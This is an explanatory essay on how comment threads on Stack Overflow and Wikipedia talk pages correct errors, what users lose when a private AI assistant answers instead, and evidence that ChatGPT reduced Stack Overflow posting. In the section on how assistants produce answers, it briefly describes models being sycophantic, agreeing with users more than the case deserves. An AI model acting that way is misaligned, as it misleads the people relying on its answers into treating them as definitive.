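# Restoring peer correction when one AI assistant replaces a crowd of commenters

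## What does a crowd of commenters do for someone seeking advice?

In peer correction, other people find errors in someone's answer and point them out where readers can see them. This happens every day on question-and-answer websites, where a stranger can write beneath an answer that it is wrong, and the next visitor sees both the answer and the objection. Someone who asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT the same question usually gets an answer that no other person has read. One page on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, shows most of what that person misses.

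In July 2010 a programmer on Stack Overflow accepted an answer to their question, marking it as the solution. In March 2013 a commenter pointed out a flaw in the answer, which *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes as "the limitation of overflow:hidden". By the time the researchers studied the page, the answer had a score of 376 and the comment had a score of 1,135.

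The disputed setting is part of CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. According to MDN's *&lt;overflow&gt; CSS type*, a reference page for web developers, it cuts off any content that doesn't fit inside the box and removes the scroll bars. Visitors can then no longer reach the hidden content with a mouse wheel or by dragging on a touch screen, although the keyboard still works. This suits a programmer who wants the extra content hidden, but one who only disliked the look of the scroll bar has made part of the page unreachable for most visitors, and may not notice because everything fits on a large screen.

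The two scores are not quite comparable. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, while a comment can only gain votes. But the comment was posted more than two years after the answer, so it had less time to collect them. Even allowing for the different scoring, many people upvoted an objection to an answer already marked as accepted.

### Six functions of peer correction

Six functions are worth separating here, because a system can perform some of them and lack the others.

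1. Finding the error. Somebody has to notice that the answer fails. Its author probably tried it on a page or two. Later readers bring their own pages, browsers and purposes, and a flaw that never appears in the author's case may appear at once in theirs. Acceptance is weak evidence on this point, since it records that one person was satisfied on one day.

2. Stating the error. A reader who discovers that the answer fails can simply leave, or can vote it down without a word. Skeet (2009), in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, a post by one of the site's most prolific contributors, called a downvote without a comment "fairly pointless", because the author does not learn what to fix. Stating an error also takes permission. The person who asked and the person who answered may comment, and so may anyone with at least 50 reputation points, the site's measure of standing. Rewriting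 someone else's answer directly takes 2,000 points, and users with fewer have to submit their edit to reviewers.

3. Showing the error beside the answer. A visible rebuttal is an objection shown beside the answer it disputes, so that later readers see both. A private email to the author would perform functions 1 and 2 and leave the next reader no wiser. Page layout matters a good deal here. Stack Overflow at first hid all comments behind a link, then dropped the rule because it hid too much. Its replacement, which the same research group describes in a companion paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*, displayed at most five comments under an answer. Those with the highest scores came first, older ones won ties, and readers had to click to see the rest.

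4. Weighting by votes. Skeet distinguishes two audiences for a vote: the author of the post and the people reading it. For readers the tally is a rough guide to what they should trust, and it is most useful to those who cannot judge the CSS for themselves. A score of 1,135 tells them that the objection is more than one person's grumble. It also lifts the comment to the top of the list, where they will see it. But votes measure approval, and approval can feed on itself. Skeet observed that an answer with a couple of votes gets more readers and so collects more votes, and someone replying to the post complained about wrong answers on specialist questions that gain votes because they "look right".

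5. Updating as facts change. An answer can be correct on the day its author writes it and wrong two years later. Under an answer recommending node-inspector, a tool for finding faults in programs, a user reported in October 2012 that it no longer worked with the latest versions of Node.js, the software it was supposed to inspect, and offered a replacement. (The example comes from Zhang and colleagues.) The overflow:hidden comment looks more like a late discovery than a change in the facts. Both were possible because the page stayed open to comment long after the original asker had what they needed.

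6. Giving the author a reason to be careful. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 reputation points and a downvote costs 2, according to Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the version of the site that companies use internally. At those rates it takes five downvotes to cancel one upvote, so carelessness is cheap if points are all that an author cares about. Zhang and colleagues put the earnings of the 2010 answer at 3,760 points, ten for each point of its score, while the commenter who corrected it earned none. Skeet's own account puts the pressure elsewhere. The lost points hardly matter, Skeet wrote, but the idea of having posted something unhelpful is disconcerting, and a downvote is a prompt to look again and then fix or delete the answer. That is the testimony of one unusually committed contributor, from the site's early days.

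Peer correction in the strict sense consists of finding, stating and showing. Votes help readers judge a correction, updating keeps the answer usable, and the author's motive to be careful leaves fewer errors to find. All of this takes time. Anyone who copied the accepted answer between July 2010 and March 2013 did so without seeing that comment, and was in much the same position as someone reading an assistant's answer today.

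### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses the question and the answer so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each pick changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, so two runs on the same question can differ in wording or in advice.

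A sample is one of the answers a model could give to the same question, which can differ in wording or substance from run to run. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that users typically see a single sample from a broad distribution, which hides both the common alternatives and the rare ones. Suppose a model asked how to remove a scroll bar would recommend overflow:hidden on seven runs out of ten and a method that keeps the page scrollable on the other three. Each user would get one answer without knowing that the other existed. On Stack Overflow, both would appear on the same page, each with its own score and comments.

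The assistant then shows its sample to one person, in a private conversation. Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the ratings go to the developer and do not appear beside the answer when somebody else asks the same question.

So an AI assistant, by design, doesn't show other people's objections (function 3) or weight them by votes (function 4). The reason to be careful (function 6) remains only in part. Developers have commercial reasons to reduce errors and can train a model to make fewer of them, but no author risks embarrassment in front of other readers over a particular answer. A model can also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or approve of its user more than the case deserves. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that sycophancy can lead people to treat an answer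 as definitive, particularly when it matches what they already believed.

Updating (function 5) is harder to classify. An assistant that searches the web, or a newer model, may give the next person a current answer without waiting years for a commenter to supply it. But the old answer stays in a private chat history, where no stranger can add a warning. A forum reader who has left the site doesn't hear about a correction either, but will see it if they return to the page.

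### What an assistant might do out of sight

Finding an error and stating it (functions 1 and 2) do not require other people, and some systems now do a version of both before the user sees an answer. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), Deep Think, a mode of the Gemini assistant, generates many ideas in parallel and can revise or combine them before giving one answer. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a more explicit loop in Aletheia, an AI agent for research mathematics. One component generates a candidate solution and another, the verifier, checks it. If the verifier finds the solution correct, it becomes the final output. A solution that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser, and if there is a critical flaw, the generator starts again.

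A third design comes closer to a comment thread. In the multi-agent version of xAI's Grok model, four or sixteen agents discuss a query and a leader agent combines their findings into the answer. By default, the user receives the leader's answer and a record of its tool calls, which are the searches and other programs it ran. According to *Multi Agent*, a page in xAI's developer documentation, xAI returns the other agents' reasoning and outputs only if a developer requests them, and then in encrypted form. One agent might well raise the equivalent of the 2013 comment, and the user would benefit if the leader accepted it. If the leader rejected it, the user would not find out about it.

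Losing the crowd's rebuttals hurts the reader only in some cases. When a check catches a plain mistake and the system repairs it, the reader doesn't need a rebuttal and is better off than the forum readers of 2011. The loss matters when the check misses the mistake or the objection depends on circumstances the assistant doesn't know. For example, whether overflow:hidden is a bad idea depends on whether visitors need to reach the hidden part of the page. The reader is best placed to say whether they do, if something prompts them to think of it.

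Past corrections can also reach an assistant through old threads. Models learn from large collections of text, some of which include question-and-answer sites. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), for example, is an openly licensed training dataset that includes questions, answers and comments from Stack Exchange, the network to which Stack Overflow belongs. In May 2024 OpenAI announced an agreement giving it access to Stack Overflow's content through a service called OverflowAPI. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that one selling point of the data is the upvote and downvote counts, which developers can use as "feedback signals" about which posts are accurate and useful.

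A model trained on such material may therefore have learned from the overflow:hidden comment and its 1,135 votes. That would shift the probabilities from which the model draws its next answer, so the user may get better advice without learning that programmers ever disagreed about it. OpenAI said in *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024) that it would bring Stack Overflow's knowledge into ChatGPT with attribution, and a user who followed an attribution back to its thread could read the comments there. But training can only pass on objections that somebody has already written down, so it offers little help with a tool released last month or a mistake the model invented.

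### When the answer is wrong anyway

Some errors will get past all of this, and then the user is the only check left. Overreliance means accepting an AI answer when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include handing a task to a system when one should not, and they stress that it describes behaviour, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer in a hurry may have little faith in an assistant and still paste in its code. So a warning that lowers people's general trust in AI reduces overreliance only if they also accept fewer wrong answers. If they start rejecting correct answers too, they are moving towards the opposite failure, underreliance.

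A visible rebuttal helps here because it gives the reader a specific reason to doubt a specific answer. Developers and researchers have three main ways to provide something similar. An interface can show several answers side by side, from the same model or different ones, so that differences between them alert the reader to doubtful points. It can also show the answer alongside objections from a critic model, which is asked or trained to find faults in another model's answer. Or people can attach notes to an assistant's answers, in a system modeled on Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate short notes that add context to posts.

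Showing several samples or a critic's objections replaces the other people with software. Both remedies are therefore vulnerable to correlated errors, which two samples or two models make on the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence. If every model has learned to recommend overflow:hidden, five matching answers are hardly better than one. Attached notes would bring people back, but enough of them would have to write and rate the notes. Community Notes uses bridging, which ranks a note by whether people who usually disagree both find it helpful, rather than by total votes as Stack Overflow does. An AI note writer, an automated account that drafts notes for human raters to accept or reject, can do part of the writing.

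## How much do comments and Wikipedia talk pages correct?

The comment about overflow:hidden was unusually popular, since 87.7% of comments on Stack Overflow answers had a score of zero when Zhang and colleagues looked in 2017. What people lose when they ask an assistant instead depends partly on how often commenters correct an answer, how often anyone acts on the correction, and whether later readers see it. Researchers have measured all three on Stack Overflow. On Wikipedia, where editors argue about each article on a separate talk page, researchers have measured the arguments and the quality of the articles, but the link between the two is harder to establish.

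### What commenters write

In the main Stack Overflow study, Zhang and colleagues drew 3,000 comments at random from an archive of 32.2 million left on answers. Two of the researchers labelled each one by hand, sentence by sentence. Before they discussed their differences, their labels for the seven main types agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A sample of 3,000 puts the percentages within about 2.4 points of the true figures.

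| Type of comment | Share of the 3,000 |
|---|---|
| Adds information, such as a clarification or another solution | 37.7% |
| Asks a question or requests more detail | 19.7% |
| Praises the answer | 17.4% |
| Points out a weakness | 17.3% |
| Irrelevant | 14.7% |
| Offers an improvement | 5.9% |
| Explains an advantage of the answer | 4.5% |

Because one comment can carry several labels, the shares add up to more than 100%, and the share of comments that either point out a weakness or offer an improvement can only be narrowed to between 17.3% and 23.2%. So roughly one comment in five is peer correction in the strict sense. Most of the weaknesses were flaws or limitations (7.9% of all comments) and errors in the code (4.6%). Only 1.0% of comments warned that an answer was out of date.

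These labels show what commenters asserted, but the researchers didn't test whether the commenters were right. Tang and Nadi (2020) offer a partial check in *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to Recommend Code Maintenance Changes*. They collected cases where a comment had led someone to edit the code in an answer, then proposed the same kind of change to 15 open-source projects that contained similar code. The maintainers of 10 projects accepted, including those of Apache Beam and NLTK, both widely used. Tang and Nadi chose which changes to propose, so the two-thirds acceptance rate can't be applied to comments in general. But it does show that some corrections from strangers persuaded people who had no stake in the original thread.

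On accepted answers, 77.1% of comments came after the asker had accepted the answer. These comments can still come within hours of the answer, because askers often accept within half an hour and about 78% of all comments arrived within a day. Many of them just say thanks. Only about a tenth of comments arrived more than 30 days after the answer, but the researchers rated a larger share of late comments as informative (81.0% after a year, compared with 70.8% on the first day). After the first month, most commenters had neither asked the question nor written the answer.

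Stack Overflow users who pointed out a weakness in an answer often could not edit it directly. Their median reputation was 465 points, and direct edits required 2,000. They could suggest an edit, but the site's guidance on doing so was muddled. Stack Overflow told users to edit the answer rather than suggest corrections in comments, yet in one case two reviewers rejected an edit, saying its author should have posted a comment or a new answer. Zhang and colleagues remark that a user who followed all this advice would have to stay silent.

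Stack Overflow removed its 50-point threshold for commenting in October 2025, according to *A new look for comments* (2025). All registered users can now comment and vote on comments, and replies appear in threads below the comment they respond to. The studies in this section describe the older design.

### Why the comment matters more than the edit

In principle a comment is temporary. Somebody points out a problem, the author or another user edits the answer, and later readers no longer need the comment. Zhang and colleagues found that this seldom happens. Of the 11.4 million answers with comments, users had never edited 61.9%, and had edited only 14.1% after a comment. The researchers call 14.1% an upper limit, because an edit that follows a comment may have nothing to do with it.

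If at most one commented answer in seven changes afterwards, most corrections exist only in the comments. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) gives an example from a Python thread. In January 2011 a user posted an answer that relied on a module called compiler. In December 2018 a commenter pointed out that Python 3 had deprecated the module and named the replacement, ast.parse. The code in the answer didn't change until September 2022. For almost four years, programmers who copied the answer without reading the comment got the old code. A system that reuses the text of answers but drops the comments puts its users in the same position.

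There are two reasons to doubt the exact figure. Many answers attract only a "thank you", which calls for no edit. The researchers also describe collecting the time of each answer's last edit and the time of its latest comment. If they simply compared the two, their count leaves out any answer whose author fixed a bug and then received a comment confirming the fix, so 14.1% would not be a true upper limit.

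Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023) report more encouraging results in *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*. They read 1,221 comments on 384 answers and classed about half as update requests, a category that includes questions asking for more detail as well as reports of faults. Users addressed 55.3% of these requests within 24 hours, and 36.5% were still unaddressed after a year, so only about 8% were addressed in between.

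That pattern explains much of the disagreement. While the author is still active, comments and edits form a quick conversation. *SOTorrent* (2018), which presents a dataset of Stack Overflow's revision history, describes as typical an exchange in which a user posted an answer, edited it three times and replied to three comments from the asker, all within 35 minutes. In a sample of 50 posts where a comment and an edit came within ten minutes of each other, the two were clearly related in 34. Once that conversation ends, the chance of an edit drops sharply, so a correction is more likely to remain only in the comment.

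Papers differ on what a lower estimate measures. Shanto and colleagues cite an earlier study by Soni and Nadi for the finding that about 5% of comments lead to an edit. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) reports that users edit 4.6% of *answers* after any comment. Both figures may come from one estimate whose unit changed as papers cited it. Either version suggests, as the 14.1% figure does, that comments usually don't lead to edits, but it shouldn't be averaged with that figure.

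### Which comments readers see

A correction made only in a comment doesn't help readers who don't see it. Stack Overflow's five-comment limit hid 4.4 million comments, or 40.5% of the total. It affected 1.3 million answers, only 11.4% of those with comments, but the pages with these answers drew about 30% of all views.

The site meant to hide the least useful comments, but Zhang and colleagues found that in practice it hid the newest. Most comments had zero votes, and the site broke ties in favour of older ones. In 92.9% of cases, a hidden comment had the same score as a visible one and was hidden only because it was posted later. Hidden comments then had little chance of collecting the votes that would bring them back, since they were out of view and Google did not index them.

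The researchers also compared 384 hidden comments with 384 displayed ones. They rated 72.9% of the hidden comments and 75.3% of the displayed ones as informative, a negligible difference, so votes barely separated informative comments from uninformative ones. Sheikhaei and colleagues similarly found that votes did not distinguish requests for an update from other comments.

The rule hid comments containing warnings about as often as it hid comments overall (40.5%). It hid 42.5% of comments containing "obsolete" or "outdate" and 38.9% of those containing "vulnerable", a word that often signals a security problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rule is much more likely to hide reports of obsolescence, but a difference of two percentage points doesn't support that.

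It is unclear how many people read even the displayed comments. When Zhang and colleagues asked 22 Stack Overflow users, nine said they read comments only occasionally and one said never. The sample is too small to rely on, but it suggests that readers may miss an objection even when it appears next to the answer.

The newer design might help, because with more voters, fewer comments should be tied at zero. In February 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) also released a test version of a wider redesign of the site. The size of any improvement will depend on whether visitors who have just found their answer vote on the comments below it.

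### Answers that go out of date

Late comments matter most when the software an answer describes has changed. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "out of date" and found 52,177 answers with such comments. When they checked matches by hand, about a quarter were false alarms, so they kept sampling until they had 669 answers confirmed to be obsolete.

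After the warning, users had updated 20.5% of the 669 answers and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases. When anyone reacted, it took 118 days on average. Users updated answers that cite outdated RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols, less often. Of 10,793 answers citing an RFC that a newer one had replaced, users had updated 611, or 5.7%.

The 20.5% figure is probably somewhat too low. To avoid threads whose topic was old software, the researchers excluded any in which the same keyword appeared in the question or an answer. But an author who responds to a warning may well add a line such as "Update: this method is now deprecated", and the filter would then have removed a thread containing a successful correction. Even if the real rate were twice as high, most obsolete answers would still have gone unchanged.

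Commenters flagged 58.4% of the 52,177 answers as out of date within 24 hours of posting, so those answers were probably already out of date when they were posted. One commenter spotted an obsolete programming interface within two minutes, and the author changed the answer. This kind of correction is closer to having a colleague read your answer before you send it than to maintaining old pages, and an assistant with access to current documentation might be able to do it without a crowd.

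Most commenters gave some evidence, such as a version number or a link (78.6% of the sampled cases), and many supplied an updated solution (44.8%). People outside the thread wrote 38.2% of the warnings, and the answerers themselves wrote 24.3%. An answerer may have left the site or the field, and one user wrote in a discussion of the problem, "I don't want to have to regularly rework my answers".

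A comment is sometimes a better remedy than an edit. The researchers judged that 63.8% of the obsolete answers still worked for people on older versions of the software. Replacing the old code would help most visitors but harm programmers who maintain ten-year-old systems. A comment saying "from version 3 onwards, use this instead" helps both groups if they see it.

### How an objection travels on Wikipedia

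People mostly comment on Stack Overflow answers written by others, but on most Wikipedia pages a reader who spots a mistake can change the text. No one owns an article, and anyone who disagrees with a change can undo it, which editors call reverting. The site keeps every version, with the editor's name, the time and a short edit summary in which the editor can explain the change. If editing back and forth doesn't settle a disagreement, editors discuss it on the talk page, which readers reach through a separate tab.

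*I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) reproduces a dispute from October 2010 over the article on climate change denial. An editor wrote on the talk page that the title was not neutral, and four minutes later renamed the article "Criticism of Climate Change". Another editor objected the same day that neutrality does not mean giving fringe claims more credibility than they have. A banner at the top of the article warned readers that its neutrality was in dispute and directed them to the talk page.

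A week later the article was back under its old name and two other editors were arguing over its first sentence. One preferred "attempts to downplay" global warming, and the other preferred "those said to be downplaying" it. The first editor reverted the second wording within hours, explaining in the edit summary that the next sentence already made clear this was an accusation. The other editor returned to the talk page to argue that the next sentence did not make that clear.

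Arguments like this could go on indefinitely, but Wikipedia's policies give editors a way to narrow them. An editor who thinks a passage is biased cites "NPOV", a shortcut to the policy requiring a neutral point of view. Other shortcuts point to guidelines on citing sources ("CITE") and conflicts of interest ("COI"). Two people who will never agree about climate change may still agree on whether a published source supports a sentence.

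If editors can't resolve a dispute themselves, any editor can open a request for comment, which invites people from outside the dispute. The editor writes a brief, neutral question on the talk page and adds a tag. Software then lists the question by subject and invites volunteers who have signed up for such requests. The discussion usually runs for about 30 days. If the participants clearly agree, they can act on the result themselves. If the result is unclear, they can ask an uninvolved editor to close the discussion. The closer weighs the arguments against policy rather than counting votes, and writes a summary of what the group decided. That decision then goes into the article, and editors can point to it if somebody raises the same objection later.

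Wikipedia talk pages do more than comment threads to settle disputes, but less to inform casual readers. A banner can show visitors that a dispute exists, but they have to read the talk page to find out what it is about. When the dispute ends, editors remove the banner and the article shows the wording that prevailed.

### Which disputes get settled

Im and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia*, collected 7,316 requests for comment from seven years of English Wikipedia and interviewed ten people who often close them. They found that discussions that would have benefited from a formal closure often lingered without one. Closing is unpaid work, and a long dispute on a specialist subject needs a volunteer who can follow it and is willing to annoy the losing side. The researchers also trained a model to predict which requests would go stale. It was right 75.3% of the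 time, and nearly as accurate when given only the first week of discussion.

De Kock and Vlachos studied another way to resolve a deadlock. If talk-page discussion fails, editors who have already discussed the matter at length can ask a volunteer to mediate at the Dispute Resolution Noticeboard. The researchers searched Wikipedia's history for banners marking a dispute and matched each one to the nearest conversation involving the editor who placed it, which gave them 7,425 disputes. They identified another 201 that had gone to mediation from the noticeboard's archive.

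The disputes that escalated were longer, with a median of 16 contributions compared with 11 for the others. Among conversations of equal length, the escalated ones had a median of three participants and the others two. Rudeness was a poor predictor of escalation. Models that scored the whole conversation for toxic or emotional language did worse than a model given only the first half of the conversation. The balance between hedging and certainty mattered more than rudeness. No model predicted escalation well. The best scored 0.29, where a perfect model would score 1 and guessing about 0.1.

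Dividing 201 by the total doesn't show that editors settle about 97% of disputes among themselves, because the two groups come from different records and a dispute that never reached mediation may have ended because one side gave up. When the researchers checked 35 cases by hand, their view of whether the disagreement was constructive matched the escalation label in only 25.

Mediation also has a mixed record. Of the 2,520 cases in the noticeboard's archive, volunteers closed 2,134 with a general label, often because the editors had not discussed the matter enough beforehand. They recorded 237 of the other 386 as successes and 149 as failures. So most requests don't get a proper hearing, though those that do have a fair chance of success.

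### Do politically mixed editors write better articles?

Finding an error often takes somebody who wants to find it. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) tested a version of this idea on Wikipedia. They asked whether more than 230,000 English-language articles about politics, social issues and science were better when their editors came from both sides of American politics.

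Wikipedia doesn't record its editors' politics, so the researchers inferred them. They compared how much text each editor contributed to articles on American conservatism and to articles on American liberalism, and turned this into a score from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Editors who wrote equally for both, or little for either, scored near zero. An article's polarization was the variance of its editors' scores, meaning the average squared distance from their mean. The variance is 0 if all the editors have the same score, and 1 if half score −1 and half score +1.

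They measured quality with a model developed by Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The model predicts from an article's content where it falls on a six-step scale, from "stub" to "featured article". They then estimated how polarization related to quality, adjusting for the article's length, its numbers of edits and editors, the editors' average experience, and how far the group leaned to one side.

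More polarized groups had better articles in all three areas. One extra unit of polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by 18.57 for politics, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. One unit is the difference between a group with no political spread and a group split evenly between the two extremes. Real groups differ far less, and the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A more realistic rise of that size would increase the odds by around 12% for political articles (18.57^0.04 ≈ 1.12) and around 3% for the other two subjects.

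The talk pages give some idea of how this might happen. Polarized groups wrote more on them, cited policies and guidelines more often, and had fewer hostile flare-ups. The most polarized third of groups discussed a 5.6% narrower range of topics than the least polarized third, but used a 23.4% more varied vocabulary.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) supports the idea with a very different kind of evidence, a comparison of the Wikipedias written in Serbian, Croatian and closely related languages. It treats political division among the Serbian edition's editors as a protection against any one faction taking control. All of these editions have talk pages, but a talk page is much less useful when everyone who dares to write on it agrees.

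Kittur and Kraut (2008), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia*, found that more editors improved an article only if they coordinated suitably, and made it worse if they did not. When an article had many editors, it helped if a small core did most of the writing. Talk page discussion did not become more useful as the number of editors grew. Both concentrated writing and discussion helped more while an article was still taking shape. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that among political articles of similar length and with a similar number of edits, those with more editors tended to have lower quality (odds ratio 0.41).

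### Do talk pages cause the improvement?

None of these studies assigned talk pages or editors to articles at random, so something else might explain the articles' quality. An article on a famous subject attracts many readers, and some of them become editors. Some editors argue on the talk page, while others add references and tidy the prose. Such an article would have both a long talk page and a high grade even if the arguments did nothing to improve it.

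Adjusting for article length and the numbers of edits and editors partly solves this problem, since famous subjects have more of all three. But it can't account for other differences, such as how much good published material exists on a subject. Adjusting for length may also hide some of a debate's benefit, because the article gets longer if the debate leads editors to add a missing side of the story.

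Part of the apparent benefit of disagreement might come from having committed editors who know the subject. People who wrote little about politics score near zero on the polarization measure, so a group can be highly polarized only if it includes people who wrote a lot for one side. The adjustment for experience accounts for this only roughly. Little evidence confirms that the scores measure political leanings well, either. The researchers could compare scores with party leanings for 28 surveyed editors, and the correlation was 0.35.

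The quality grade doesn't measure accuracy. The Wikimedia model grades an article on its content but doesn't check claims against sources, so a long, well-organised article with a false date could score highly. This is a serious gap for a report about correcting errors, because a talk page might remove many errors without raising an article's grade, or the reverse.

A better test would invite outside editors to a random half of ongoing disputes. Experts who didn't know which disputes were in which half could then count the factual errors before and after. Without such an experiment, the strongest evidence for a causal effect comes from individual edits. In the climate dispute, the edit history shows how editors changed and restored one sentence and what reasons they gave. On Stack Overflow, the link between a comment and an edit is often clearer. Tang and Nadi looked for comments mentioning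 code that somebody else then added to or removed from the answer. They checked 1,910 such matches by hand and confirmed 1,482. In one example from Shanto and colleagues, a commenter noted that a line of Python needed axis=1 to join two columns side by side, and the next version of the answer included it.

Objections do change particular sentences and lines of code, sometimes for the better. Talk pages plausibly also raise the average quality of articles, since the association holds in three subject areas and there is a sensible explanation of how they would do so. But the effect is probably modest, and some of the association probably reflects the attention that important articles get anyway.

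### How each site performs the six functions

Readers of Stack Overflow can see the objection, but the error often remains. Wikipedia is better at changing the text, but most readers never learn that anyone objected. The table rates each site on the six functions of peer correction. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and, where nobody has measured a function directly, on the site's design.

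| Function | Stack Overflow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding the error | Good where people run the code and see it fail; weaker on pages that few people visit | Good on contested subjects with mixed editors; weak where everyone agrees |
| 2. Stating the error | Good: most warnings about obsolete answers come with evidence | Good: policies help editors say exactly what is wrong |
| 3. Showing it beside the answer | Good for the first five comments, poor for the rest | Poor: a banner can announce a dispute, but the argument is on another page |
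| 4. Weighting objections | Poor: most comments have no votes | Fair: closers weigh the arguments, but many disputes never get a closer |
| 5. Updating as facts change | Poor once the first day has passed | Better by design, since most readers can edit the page at once |
| 6. Giving the author a reason to be careful | Fair: the author's name and score are public | Mixed: others can revert careless work, but no single author answers for the article |

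To repair the fifth function on Stack Overflow, Zhang and colleagues propose giving reputation points or badges to people who use comments to update answers. The site's experience with badges for editing suggests that such rewards could encourage bad edits. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) reports that Wang and colleagues studied more than 2.3 million answers and found that users made far more revisions on the days when they earned a badge. Other users were also more likely to undo those revisions, often because they were wrong or badly formatted.

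## Are assistants replacing these crowds?

Comments and talk pages correct errors only while enough people read, ask and object. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a programmer with a broken web page could get an answer in seconds without posting anything. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has since fallen by more than half. Evidence from other communities is more mixed, and where a crowd has shrunk, it isn't always clear that an assistant was the cause.

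### Stack Overflow's decline

Stack Overflow was already losing activity before ChatGPT. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, counted its questions and answers and found a gradual fall from roughly 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the weekly count dropped to about 40,000. At the earlier rate, a loss of that size would have taken almost three years. (The paper says more than five, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

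The researchers estimated ChatGPT's part in this using difference-in-differences, which here compares the change on Stack Overflow with the change over the same weeks on similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Suppose Stack Overflow's posts fall by a third while posts on the comparison sites fall by a tenth. Stack Overflow has kept 67% of its activity and the others have kept 90%, so its relative fall is about 26% (0.67 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.74).

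They chose four comparison sites. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, who could not officially use ChatGPT. The other two covered university and research mathematics, at a time when the free version of ChatGPT did badly even on advanced high-school exams. Their model was

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the release, otherwise 0) + error.

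The site effect accounts for lasting differences in size, and the week effect accounts for holidays and anything else that affected all five sites at once. β measures the remaining change. Its estimate is −0.163, an average fall of 15% over the six months (1 − e^−0.163 ≈ 0.15). A second version of the model estimated the effect separately for each week. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

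The researchers call 25% a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too. That holds only if nothing else affected Stack Overflow alone in those months, since the method would attribute its effect to ChatGPT. But the five sites had moved in similar ways during 2022, and the result held when the researchers allowed each site its own long-term trend. It is also hard to think of another cause that would have started so abruptly in the same weeks.

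The researchers found no significant change in the votes each post received in its first five weeks, which suggests that ChatGPT did not take away only the dull or repetitive questions. Posting also fell at every level of experience relative to the comparison sites, by 8% among first-time users, slightly over 20% among the groups in between, and 15% among people with more than 100 earlier posts. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking, which is bad for peer correction because they are probably the people best able to spot a mistake.

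However, votes are a rough measure of quality, and the researchers did not count comments, so the number of corrections per answer could have changed without affecting their results.

Later figures show a larger decline, but they have no comparison group. Weekly posts had fallen to 30,000 by May 2024. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their estimate that far, because by then people in Russia and China had capable models of their own and newer models had become better at mathematics. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* that new questions fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. Comparing a November with a December probably exaggerates the drop slightly, since programmers ask less over the holidays.

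ChatGPT accounts for only part of the 76.5% fall, because the site was already shrinking. Pang and colleagues say AI sped up the decline but was not its only cause. They also point to disputes that soured relations between the company and its volunteers, including a moderators' strike in 2023 over its policy on AI-written content and protests in 2024 over its deal with OpenAI, though both of these were partly about AI. The 25% is the better estimate of ChatGPT's own effect, but it covers only the first six months.

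### Advice communities on Reddit

If assistants were replacing crowds everywhere, Reddit should have declined too, since many of its thousands of communities exist to answer practical questions about tax, car repairs or tenancy law. Earlier studies disagreed about whether it did. Gao and Hahn found an 8.3% decline across 17 advice communities, while Burtch, Lee and Chen found no decline in communities for software developers.

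In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) think part of the disagreement comes from poor comparisons. Both earlier studies compared each community with itself a year before, so any trend already under way would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki instead compared 26 informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, over the same months. People in the hobby communities mostly share projects and photographs, which ChatGPT is less likely to replace.

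The study compared December 2021 to May 2022 with the same months a year later. Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so the result is compatible with no change but not with the 8.3% decline Gao and Hahn reported.

The most useful part of the study is a test of its method. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the calculation for 66 earlier "placebo" dates, starting in 2017, each time pretending that ChatGPT had appeared on that date. ChatGPT did not exist then, so any effect in these results must come from noise or existing trends.

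The placebo test mattered most for six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. It showed that ChatGPT's release made no detectable difference to the rate at which they were losing posts. After the release, their posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002), which on its own would look like strong evidence that people had taken their questions to a chatbot. But all 66 placebo dates also showed a decline, averaging about 18%, because these communities had been losing almost a fifth of their posts every year for at least five years before ChatGPT existed.

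For the informational communities, the placebo results averaged close to zero, as they should, but ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. Because they varied this much in years when nothing had happened, the 3.4% limit looks slightly optimistic. A fall of 5% would be hard to rule out, though one as large as Stack Overflow's still seems very unlikely.

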